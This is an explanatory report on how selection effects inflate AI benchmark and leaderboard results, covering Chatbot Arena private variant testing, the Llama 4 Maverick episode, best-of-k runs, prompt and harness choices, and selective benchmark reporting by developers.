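A calculation by hand gives a similar answer. A vote between two equally good models is like a coin toss, so after n votes the share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near equality, each extra rating point raises the chance of winning by about 0.00144. Dividing the first number by the second converts the error into rating points:

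standard error ≈ 347 / √n

Singh and colleagues give the same formula in their appendix. It also fits the published board well. The leader in mid-November 2026 had 4,273 votes, for which the formula gives a margin of 10 points either way, the same margin Arena listed.

Arena and Singh and colleagues hardly disagree about how much luck adds when the variants are identical. At 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.3 points. Multiplying that by 2.25, the expected maximum for 50 normal draws, gives an expected gain of 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 because they use the approximate formula. Arena's figure of 11 is a little lower than 14, perhaps because scores vary less when many votes are ties. If a third of the votes were ties, the 14 points would fall to about 12.

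The table gives the expected luck, in rating points, for other numbers of votes and variants, if the variants are equally good and their errors are independent. Independence is a fair assumption because Arena's rules require every battle to include at least one publicly available model, so private variants never face each other.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
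|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 7.8 | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena calls the effect tiny, arguing that a model has at least 3,000 votes and a developer has at most 50 variants. But in its main reply, Arena wrote that it had been listing models tested before release once they had received 2,000 votes since testing began. Its current minimum is 1,000. With 1,000 votes, the top-scoring of 50 equally good variants would look 25 points better than it is, more than twice the figure Arena gave.

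Whether 11 or 25 points is a lot depends on how close together the models are. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-place model on the Arena would win only 58% of votes against the model in 20th. That is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points per place. Arena's 11 points of luck would therefore move a model about four places in that part of the table, and 25 points about eight, so a small difference in measured quality can still decide which models are in the top five.

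Hays and colleagues measured more directly how much extra copies of a model can improve its best rank. They treated the scores on the Arena's largest boards on 1 January 2026 as true, added one to five identical copies of a model, simulated the votes, and recorded the best rank that any copy reached. With a single extra copy, some models rose seven places or more. The gains were largest on boards such as Coding and Expert, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer, and for models whose scores were close together.

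In that simulation, all the copies are public and stay on the board, so it does not model private testing. But in both cases the gain arises because each copy collects its own votes and has its own chance of a lucky score. Hays and colleagues prove that on a board with enough models and votes, any developer with a realistic but uncertain chance of first place benefits from entering another copy.

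Ranks near the top can also change for other reasons. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that dropping 0.003% of the Arena's votes was enough to replace the model in first place. Messing also used Arena battles to study rankings in which language models act as the judges. Designs that averaged over sources of noise, such as the choice of judge, reduced the potential range of gaming by about 43%, because less noisy scores give a developer fewer lucky results to select from.

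### What fresh votes remove

Arena next argued that a lucky score does not last, because new users keep voting after a model's release and their votes serve as a retest. It wrote that selection bias "quickly goes to zero" as these votes come in.

How quickly the luck fades after release depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from private testing. If Arena discards them, the luck disappears at once. Hays and colleagues likewise say that developers can't benefit from noise in private testing if that data plays no part in the public ranking. If Arena keeps the old votes and adds new ones, the luck is only diluted. Suppose a developer chose the best of 27 equal variants after 2,000 votes each, for an expected 16 points of luck. Adding 2,000 new votes would halve that to 8 points, and it would take 14,000 new votes in total to bring it down to 2.

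The board's most popular models do collect votes on that scale. The runner-up in mid-November 2026 had more than 20,000. But a new model gets much of its publicity in its first days on the board, when the private votes have the most weight, and companies announce a first place when they reach it. Luck from private testing is therefore a larger problem for readers of the launch announcement than for people who look up the ranking months later, when its effect is minor.

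### Gains from real differences

Most of the gain that Singh and colleagues describe would remain after fresh votes. In their example with 50 variants, 43 of the 47 points would remain however many people voted, because the chosen variant has a higher true score on the Arena. Singh and colleagues write in their appendix that the bias does not vanish. The technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, faults them for treating a real difference between variants as noise. In its main reply, Arena added that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and that developers and the public both benefit from early feedback.

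Arena's position is sound as a claim about models. If a company builds 27 versions and releases the one that people like best, users get a better product, and the board is right to rank it higher. Arena's case also gets stronger as the claimed gain grows, because a larger share of the gain comes from real differences between variants. If the true scores of ten variants had a standard deviation of 65 points, choosing among them after 3,000 votes each would gain about 100 points, with only one point due to luck.

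Private testing can mislead readers who use the board to compare developers. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, where family A was weaker on average but had private testing and family B could submit only one model. Family A finished higher because its developer had picked from the upper end of its range, while B's developer had to choose without private test results. The board would rank the two released models correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that A's developer builds better models on average.

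They point out that developers often finish several candidates that are about equally good overall but have different strengths. A clear lead on the Arena can settle which one to release. Every developer in that position would want this information, so it matters which developers know they can get it.

If a variant that wins more votes on the Arena is also better elsewhere, private testing is ordinary product development with an unusually large panel of testers. But if it wins because Arena voters like its style, choosing variants by Arena score raises the score more than the quality. Researchers could not distinguish these cases by collecting more votes from the same kind of voter.

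Singh and colleagues tried to test this by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

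The gain on ArenaHard is far too large to be sampling error. Arena objected to Singh and colleagues presenting it as a 112% improvement available on Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. They had chosen ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models and may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

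The MMLU scores show only that training on Arena conversations did not add factual knowledge, which few people would have expected it to do. A better comparison would have used open-ended requests from another group of users, such as a company's own customers. The experiment therefore shows that Arena-style data helps a great deal on Arena-style prompts, but not how far the benefit extends to other conversations.

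### Llama 4 Maverick

In their conference abstract, Singh and colleagues describe a provider that tested 27 private variants before it released one model publicly, which ranked second on the leaderboard. The provider was Meta, and the model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Users soon complained, and Meta acknowledged that it had entered a chatbot optimised specifically for the benchmark, The Decoder reports. When Meta submitted the ordinary Maverick, it did significantly worse.

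Luck can explain very little of this. Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, the best would have scored about 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, or 22 after 1,000. The optimised version still appeared in the sample table that LMArena computed from votes released in July 2025, well after its launch. People did prefer its answers, and more votes would only have confirmed that.

The first of two problems was that the ranked model was not the ordinary Maverick, so its score did not apply to the model most people would use. Singh and colleagues had noted, in general terms, that nothing guaranteed that the version on the public leaderboard matched the one available to customers. Requiring the two to be identical would solve this problem.

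An identity rule would not solve the second problem, which is tuning for Arena voters. If Meta had released the optimised version to everyone, the score would have been accurate for the product but would still have come partly from that tuning. Some of the tuning may have made the model more pleasant to talk to anywhere, and some may have been useful only for winning votes. Comparing the two versions on the Arena can't separate these effects, so doing that requires scores for both versions on other tasks.

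The episode also doesn't show how much private testing itself contributed. Meta could have tuned a model for conversation without the Arena, using its own paid raters. The 27 private tests presumably made it easier to find out which tuning worked, but how much easier is unknown because their scores are not public.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A developer that hosts its own models sees every prompt Arena users send them, so testing more private variants also gives it more data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer whose models ran on someone else's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving its models.

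Arena data is useful partly because the prompts repeat. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Fully open-source models received a further 8.9%.

Arena objected that the last of these figures made open models look scarce, and put their real share at 40.9%. The two sides were counting different things, and the paper's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. They still disagree about fairness. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gives visitors a better experience, and the largest laboratories often have several of the best.

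The paper's comparison of how often companies' models appeared in battles is its most striking but least reliable. Singh and colleagues report that some Google and OpenAI models took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Each figure is a company's highest daily rate in a sample of between 100 and about 200 battles a day. OpenAI's comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles on 28 February 2025. A company with more models in the sample has more chances of an unusually high day, so the comparison is itself subject to a winner's curse. The gap is much too wide for this to explain all of it, but the difference in typical rates is probably smaller.

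### The rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests, with no option to withdraw one, and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three per provider at a time. They also wanted Arena to remove old models evenly across proprietary and open developers and list those it removed. They counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena had officially retired only 47 of them.

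In its reply in spring 2025, Arena accepted some of this criticism. It said it would clearly mark retired models and state that every provider may test several variants. It also proposed to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, and to keep the label until 2,000 more votes had come in. A developer that tested exactly ten variants would have had no label, although the score of the best of ten equally good variants is still about 12 points too high after 2,000 votes.

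Arena closed that gap on 18 September 2025 by introducing the "preliminary" tag, which, according to its changelog, applies regardless of how many variants the developer tested. Unlike the spring plan, the rule doesn't specify how many fresh votes a model needs to lose the tag. The 2026 policy doesn't either, and it leaves open whether pre-release votes still count toward the score after the tag is removed.

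The 2026 policy keeps the two features that Singh and colleagues most wanted to change: private results, and no limit on variants except the capacity of Arena's system. Arena removes each model from the site after testing and shares the test conversations with the developer to help improve the model. Arena now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

Arena also has rules against the kind of substitution that happened with Maverick. They apply when a developer makes a model available on the Arena first and promises a general release within two weeks. The developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can evaluate the released version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules don't stop a developer from tuning a model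 for Arena voters, provided that it releases the same model to everyone.

Little public evidence shows how far scores move after release. In May 2026 Arena updated the score of OpenAI's gpt-image-2 on its image boards, explaining that the new score reflected its full user base and that scores stabilise as public use grows. In July it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's claude-fable-5 on four boards using only votes from 1 July onwards, which shows that it can drop a model's earlier votes. The changelog does not give the scores before and after either change, or the reason for the second one.

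Arena has the data to measure the effect. For each model that has carried the preliminary tag, it could publish the rating from the private votes alone, the rating from votes after release, and the number of variants the developer tested. If luck matters, ratings should be lower after release on average, and the drop should be larger for developers that tested more variants. The voters and their prompts can also change at release, so a drop for a single model would prove little. A comparison across a few dozen models would be much more informative, especially if it included models whose developers tested only one variant.

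## Reporting the best run in machine learning papers and model releases

Arena knows how many variants each developer tested, but when a research group or a company scores its own model on a benchmark, usually only its staff know how many attempts came before the published score.

Those attempts can happen at several stages. Training starts from random numbers, set by a *seed*, so the same recipe gives a slightly different model with each seed. Researchers also choose training settings, such as how fast the model learns. After training, the model's score depends on the prompt (the instructions given with each question), on the answers it happens to produce, and on the *harness*, the software that passes it the tasks and keeps track of its work. These choices multiply, so four seeds, five settings and three prompts make 60 possible scores, before anyone reruns the model or changes the harness.

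A choice that raises a model's score helps customers only if it comes with the product. A company that picks the best of several trained models ships that model, so customers get whatever part of its lead was real. They benefit from a well-chosen prompt or harness only if the company supplies it. They gain nothing from a lucky set of answers, because the model will generate new answers for them.

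### Choosing among trained models

In the 2010s, machine learning papers commonly reported "best single model" performance. Researchers trained several copies of a model, picked the one with the highest score on a validation set, and reported that copy's score on a separate test set. Bajgar and colleagues objected that this score describes only one copy, while readers want to know how well the method usually performs. They searched all 194 papers accepted in 2017 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 174 had a heading about experiments, but only 11 mentioned confidence intervals and another 11 mentioned statistical tests.

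They also measured how much the random seed affects accuracy. Among 74 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seeds, the middle half of the accuracy scores spanned 0.98 points. Among 370 copies of a reading-comprehension model, the middle half spanned 1.20 points. The median gaps between successive published results on the same two benchmarks were 0.86 and 1.15 points, so a typical published advance was no larger than the difference between a fairly good and a fairly bad training run of the same model.

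A separate validation set removes much of this luck. If scores are normally distributed, Bajgar and colleagues show that the copy with the best validation score out of n has an expected test score of

average test score + correlation × spread × m(n)

where the correlation is between validation and test scores, the spread is the standard deviation of the test scores, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For the image classifier, the spread was about 0.7 points and the correlation only 0.10. Choosing the best of ten copies on validation data would therefore raise the test score by about 0.1 points. Choosing it on the test data itself would raise the published score by 1.1 points, nearly all of it luck. A developer that compares candidate models directly on a public benchmark is in the second position.

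The validation set doesn't remove the advantage of a larger budget. When training settings varied, the reading model's expected test score rose from 61.3% after one training run to 63.5% after twenty. A reader who sees two methods with those scores can't tell whether the second method is better or its inventors trained more copies.

### The expected best for a given budget

In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed publishing the search budget along with the result. Their measure, *expected validation performance*, is the best validation score a researcher should expect after n trials with randomly chosen settings. They recommend plotting it as a curve, from one trial up to the number actually run. Researchers can estimate the curve from the scores of the original search, without further experiments.

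Suppose a researcher ran B trials and sorted the scores from lowest, x₁, to highest, x_B. The estimated best of n trials is

sum over i of xᵢ × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

If you draw n of the B scores at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that all n come from the lowest i scores is (i/B)ⁿ. The bracketed term is therefore the chance that the highest score drawn is the i-th lowest of the B scores.

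In an invented example, method A scored 70, 71, 72 and 73 in four trials, and method B scored 60, 66, 74 and 78. For n = 2, the weights from the lowest score to the highest are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives 72.1 for A and 73.4 for B.

| Trials, n | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 72.6 | 76.2 |

A paper that reported only the two maximums, 73 and 78, would make B look better for everyone, even though someone who can run only one trial should use A.

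Dodge and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of crossing with real models. They ran 50 trials each of a neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on sorting film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better beyond that. In a comparison of three ways of representing words, one did best with less than two hours of computing, another with between about six hours and a day, and the third with around ten days. They also used published scores to estimate the computing needed to match them, and estimated that one earlier result had taken about 18 days on a graphics processor, a figure its paper did not report.

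The curve assumes that trials are independent. Another weakness is that it shows the best *validation* score, which still reflects the luck of selection. A year earlier, Bajgar and colleagues had applied the same weights to the test scores of models ranked by validation score, which avoids this second problem.

Other researchers then showed that the estimate is too low on average. Their unbiased alternative, which draws the n scores without repeats, gives 74.7 instead of 73.4 for method B with two trials. In their 2021 comparison, Dodge and colleagues still preferred the original. In simulations with 30 trials, it had a smaller average squared error than both the unbiased version and a third version they tested, which had an even larger downward bias.

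In the test with two text classifiers, the unbiased estimator picked the wrong classifier more often than the biased ones did. That test set n equal to B, the number of trials run. The unbiased estimate of the best of B trials is the highest observed score, so the result is also evidence against the older habit of reporting the maximum. The highest score depends on one trial, while the biased estimates give some weight to all of them.

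Reporting practice seems to have changed only partly. Dodge and colleagues (2019) checked fifty papers from the 2018 meeting of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, and found that none reported every item they recommended. In 2021 the same team wrote that researchers often reported only the best model they found, although a few papers had begun to use the curves. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still listed as common the practice of reporting the winner's score on the data used to choose it. This evidence can't show how frequent the practice is now. Some recent results state what a run cost or how many answers the model could give, but neither figure shows how many complete runs the developer discarded.

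### Several answers or several runs

Some kinds of best-of-k are perfectly legitimate. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With three correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 30% and pass@4 is 83%. This is the unbiased estimate of the expected best of k, applied to scores of 0 and 1.

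Pass@k is informative when answers are easy to check, as when a program either passes its tests or fails. Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does. Because the number of attempts is stated, readers know the score doesn't describe a single answer. Comparing it with a rival's score for one attempt would be misleading.

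A system can also choose among its own answers. In majority voting, the model answers each question several times and submits the most common answer. This doesn't require the answer key, so a customer can repeat the procedure and expect the same accuracy. Developers should publish the number of answers per question with the score, because the customer has to pay for all of them.

Picking the best of several full runs is different because it requires the answer key, which a customer with a new question doesn't have. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. Its pass@4 is 99.6%, while the best of four full runs would average about 77%. Although 77% is much closer to 75%, it is the misleading figure because readers will take it for the model's ordinary score.

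An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of how much luck can affect the score of a full run. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answer 1,001 law questions ten times under each of five prompts, at a temperature of 1.0. The model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 11.6% of the question-prompt combinations. Even if each of those were a coin toss, the standard error from answer variation would be only about 0.5 points, and the best of ten runs would score about 0.8 points above the average run. For a model that gets about 35% of the questions right, answer variation would then make up at most an eighth of the total sampling variance, far less than the half that Wang's fitted model implied. The share evidently differs a lot between models and tests. It may be larger for models that reason at length before answering, since an early slip can change the final answer.

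### Searching for a better prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested automated prompt search with eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The search program developed prompts on 100 questions, with a budget of between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens (pieces of text processed by the model). One method, random search, kept ten prompts, and the other, DSPy, a toolkit that has the model write candidate instructions, kept six. The researchers then scored these prompts on 1,251 mathematics or 1,101 law questions, picked the one with the highest score, and compared its score on those same questions with a reference value.

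The winner's score was above the reference at every budget, for both subjects and both methods. The table gives the average gap across the eleven models, in percentage points.

| Subject and search method | 500K tokens | 1.5M | 3M | 6.5M | All budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 5.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Law, random search | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
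| Law, DSPy | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These gaps include any real superiority of the best prompt as well as luck. The reference is the expected score of a rule that picks one of the kept prompts at random, with somewhat better odds for higher-scoring prompts. At the setting Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another is only about 11% more likely to be chosen, so the reference is close to the average score of the kept prompts. That may explain why the gap is largest for random search on the smallest budget, where the program had the least chance to weed out poor prompts.

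Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare the winner's score with a target that also picks the single best prompt, which lowers the average overstatement to 0.22 points. But this check redraws questions from the original set and treats the observed scores as the true ones, so it leaves out the luck already in those scores. By the formula for correlated attempts, if ten prompts were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, luck would add about 1.4 points on the mathematics questions. Some prompts really are better, so the actual amount is probably between the two figures. In two smaller checks on fresh law questions, the prompt that the search program chose beat the random rule by 0.35 and 0.8 points.

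The same distinction affects the paper's finding about decisions. The winner's score correctly indicated whether tuning beat the default prompt in 109 of 176 cases when checked against the reference, and in 165 when checked against its own target. Most of the apparent errors therefore arose because the reference reflects whether a typical kept prompt beat the default, while the winner's score reflects whether the best one did.

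A simulation by Zhang and colleagues gives every prompt the same true score of about 60% on a 500-question test, so any differences between scores are due to luck. On average, the highest of three scores was 1.5 points above the true score, the highest of ten was 3.1 points above it, and the highest of fifty was 4.0 points above it. When one system tried 50 prompts and an equally good rival tried three, the system with 50 came out ahead 94% of the time, about its share of the 53 attempts. In a similar simulation with 50 equal candidates, a standard 95% confidence interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49% of the time.

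Tuning the prompt for one model but not the other can distort a comparison by more than this. With default prompts, Qwen2.5-3B scored 24.9% on the mathematics questions and GLM-4 25.5%. After DSPy's largest search, the reference value for Qwen2.5-3B was 30.2%, while GLM-4's was still 25.5%. These reference values don't depend on selecting a lucky high score, so most of the five-point gain is real. Either model's developer could still choose which comparison to publish.

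### The software around the model

The harness, or test setup, can matter more than any of these choices. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a system must work out the rules and the goal for itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. TecStudio's headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), gives the score without qualification. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that the model needed a special setup to reach it. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

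The organisers had published a fuller comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions, so the model can reuse earlier work. Both sets of scores below come from the same model at different reasoning levels.

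| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Sampling error can't produce a gap this large, and a retest in the same two harnesses would presumably show it again.

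The table also contains a small example of best-of-k. In the Provider Adapter, scores don't rise steadily with effort, and the highest is about 1 point above the average of the four. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% in its opening summary without naming the harness or the effort setting. ARC Prize lists the other settings, so readers can see that choosing among them added about 1 point, while choosing the harness added 37.

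Publishing both figures did not prevent misleading comparisons. TNW reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already disputed Sol's score. According to The Decoder, it argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and it ran Sol with settings that preserved the model's reasoning, which the official harness discarded after every action. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The adapted score is more useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's own software, if customers can use the same features. Someone comparing companies needs either one harness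 for all or an equally well-adapted one for each. A standard harness is fair only if it doesn't suit one company's models better, and The Decoder describes a dispute about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model in an outdated way.

### Comparing published scores with reruns

An outsider who doesn't know how many runs a developer made can still repeat the test. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It compared its own results with the published scores of eight leading models, each from a different developer and released between 2023 and 2025.

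| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The data make large exaggerations on this benchmark unlikely, but the test is poor at detecting lucky runs. Epoch AI's standard errors, between 2.0 and 3.2 points, are about what the choice of 198 questions alone would produce. Both scores come from the same questions, so that part of the error affects them equally and shouldn't count in the comparison.

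As a result, GPT-5's published score would have had to exceed Epoch AI's by 4.3 points to stand out. If frontier models' answers varied as much as Qwen3-8B's did on the law questions, the best of ten runs on GPQA Diamond would gain only about 2 points and the best of fifty less than 3, so every developer could have published its best run without standing out.

The direction of the differences is more informative than their individual significance. Developers published seven of the scores themselves, while Mistral's came from an outside evaluator. Six of the seven are higher than Epoch AI's. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least six would be higher about one time in 16. The seven scores are higher by an average of 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.4 points if the differences are treated as a random sample, so the average difference is probably more than noise.

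Publishing the best of three or four runs would produce an excess of about that size, under the same assumption about answer variation, but better prompts, more reasoning time or a different way of extracting the final answer could explain it just as well. Developers could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the scores of all their runs under the final setup. If the headline figure is the average of those runs, the remaining difference must come from how the two sides ran the test.

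## Choosing which benchmarks to enter

A developer could make its model look better by omitting the benchmarks where the model does badly, even if every score it publishes is the average of many careful runs. Repeating a published test can show that a score was too high, but in this case it would confirm every score and wouldn't show which benchmarks the developer left out.

Leaving out benchmarks can raise a model's published average because models have particular strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten equally hard benchmarks, and the model's true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the five best scores, their average will be about 3.7 points higher than the average of all ten. Adding questions to each benchmark wouldn't reduce this gain, because it comes from differences in the model's true scores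 rather than from luck.

### An example with one missing score

Suppose two models have the following true scores on three benchmarks that matter equally to a buyer.

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 75 |
| Second | 60 | 65 |
| Third | 40 (not published) | 55 |

B leads 65 to 60 over the full set. But A's developer publishes only the first two scores, so a reader who averages each developer's published scores will put A ahead, 70 to 65.

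Part of the error arises because the third benchmark is harder for both models and only B's average includes it. Readers can remove that part by comparing the models only on the two benchmarks they share, where both average 70. This tie still overstates A's performance relative to B, because A is 15 points behind on the benchmark it skipped.

A more general approach is to estimate how hard each benchmark is and allow for it:

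score = ability − difficulty + error

Each model has one ability and each benchmark has one difficulty. The error covers everything else, including luck and a model's particular strengths or weaknesses on that benchmark. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the published scores. In the example, only B has a score on the third benchmark. That score helps estimate the benchmark's difficulty but doesn't affect the comparison with A, so the two models tie again.

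With two models, this method always gives the same gap as comparing them on shared benchmarks. With more models, it can also make indirect comparisons. Suppose A and B have no test in common. A scores 80 on a coding test where a third model, C, scores 70, and B scores 55 on a law test where C scores 50. A is 10 points better than C and B is 5 points better than C, so the method puts A 5 points ahead of B.

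The adjustment assumes that no score is missing because of a weakness particular to that model. Scores can be missing because a benchmark is hard, a model is weak in general, or a test is expensive. In the example, the method would predict a score of 55 for A on the third benchmark, the same as B's. The true score is 40. If the developer withheld it because it was low, the adjustment fails in the case where readers most need it.

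The organisers can also count a missing score as zero, which gives A an average of 46.7 and exaggerates B's lead from 5 points to 18.3. Or they can refuse to rank a model until it has a score on every benchmark. The table shows the result under each rule if A's developer publishes all three scores, the first two, or only the first.

| Rule | All three | First two | First only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of published scores | B by 5 | A by 5 | A by 15 |
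| Shared benchmarks only | B by 5 | Tie | A by 5 |
| Adjusted for difficulty | B by 5 | Tie | A by 5 |
| Missing score counts as zero | B by 5 | B by 18.3 | B by 38.3 |
| No rank for incomplete entries | B by 5 | A has no rank | A has no rank |

A's developer gains from withholding scores under the first three rules and loses under the other two. But counting a missing score as zero also penalises developers who had a good reason for the omission. Random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so a zero places an untested model below one that guesses. When a new benchmark appears, every older model would get a zero until someone tested it.

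A leaderboard that refuses to rank incomplete entries avoids inventing scores for the missing tests, but it favours developers who can afford every test. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites one project that spent $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once.

Without assuming anything about A's missing third score, a reader can work out that it would have to be above 55 for A's average over the full set to beat B's. A scored 80 and 60 on benchmarks where B scored 75 and 65, so a third score above 55 is about as likely as not if the score is missing for reasons unrelated to its value, and much less likely if the developer looked at it before deciding to withhold it.

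### How often a method can be made to look best

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the choice of datasets can affect which forecasting method ranks first. The researchers scored 13 methods for predicting the next values in a series, such as monthly tourist numbers, on 13 datasets. They then ranked the methods on every possible selection of those datasets and counted how many methods came first on at least one selection.

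By choosing four of the 13 datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, researchers could make 46% of the methods come first and 77% finish in the top three. There are 715 possible choices, so even a mediocre method has many chances to rank well. With three datasets, 54% of the methods could come first and 92% could finish in the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still finish in the top three.

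Selecting datasets helped some methods much more than others. The ranks of two neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranged from 1st to 13th on individual datasets, yet Informer could look best on a selection of five datasets and TCN on a selection of six. ETS, a classical statistical method, had a more stable rank. As with best-of-k, choosing after seeing the results favours methods whose results vary more.

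These percentages describe what a determined researcher could do, not how often researchers do it. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" even for a random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme example, using a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series. The collection's maintainers invented a deliberately bad method, which discards the first quarter of every series and then applies a standard distance measure. By reporting only 20 chosen datasets, they could show it beating the standard measure on every one. They also found papers that reported 22 datasets, or 48 out of 85, without explaining the choice, but could not tell whether those authors had picked favourable ones.

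### What developers choose to highlight

AI developers have far more than 13 tests to choose from. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release.

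Only about one in 14 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of six or more developers (calculated by subtraction). AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, was the most common, appearing in 46.8% of announcements. The 15th most common appeared in 16.0%.

Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, and developers often publish more results in technical documents called model cards. But the variety of benchmarks doesn't seem to arise only because announcements are short. *SLR-Eval* (2026) also searched model cards and system cards, for releases by six developers in the year to 21 October 2026. It found 26 public benchmarks for coding alone across 39 releases, after merging different versions of the same test.

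Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. The data show that comparison is difficult, but the use of different benchmarks doesn't by itself prove that developers select favourable results. The releases include models for images, sound and video as well as text, and a speech benchmark can't test a model that doesn't process speech. More than a quarter of the benchmarks first came out in 2025, so they weren't available for some of that year's earlier releases. Developers also drop old tests once every good model scores near 100%.

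Even if developers chose benchmarks at random from a long list, many benchmarks would have only one user. But a developer could use the same 15 tests as its rivals and omit only the one where it trails. This favourable selection would hardly affect the measured fragmentation. Researchers would need the withheld scores to detect it, and the dataset contains none.

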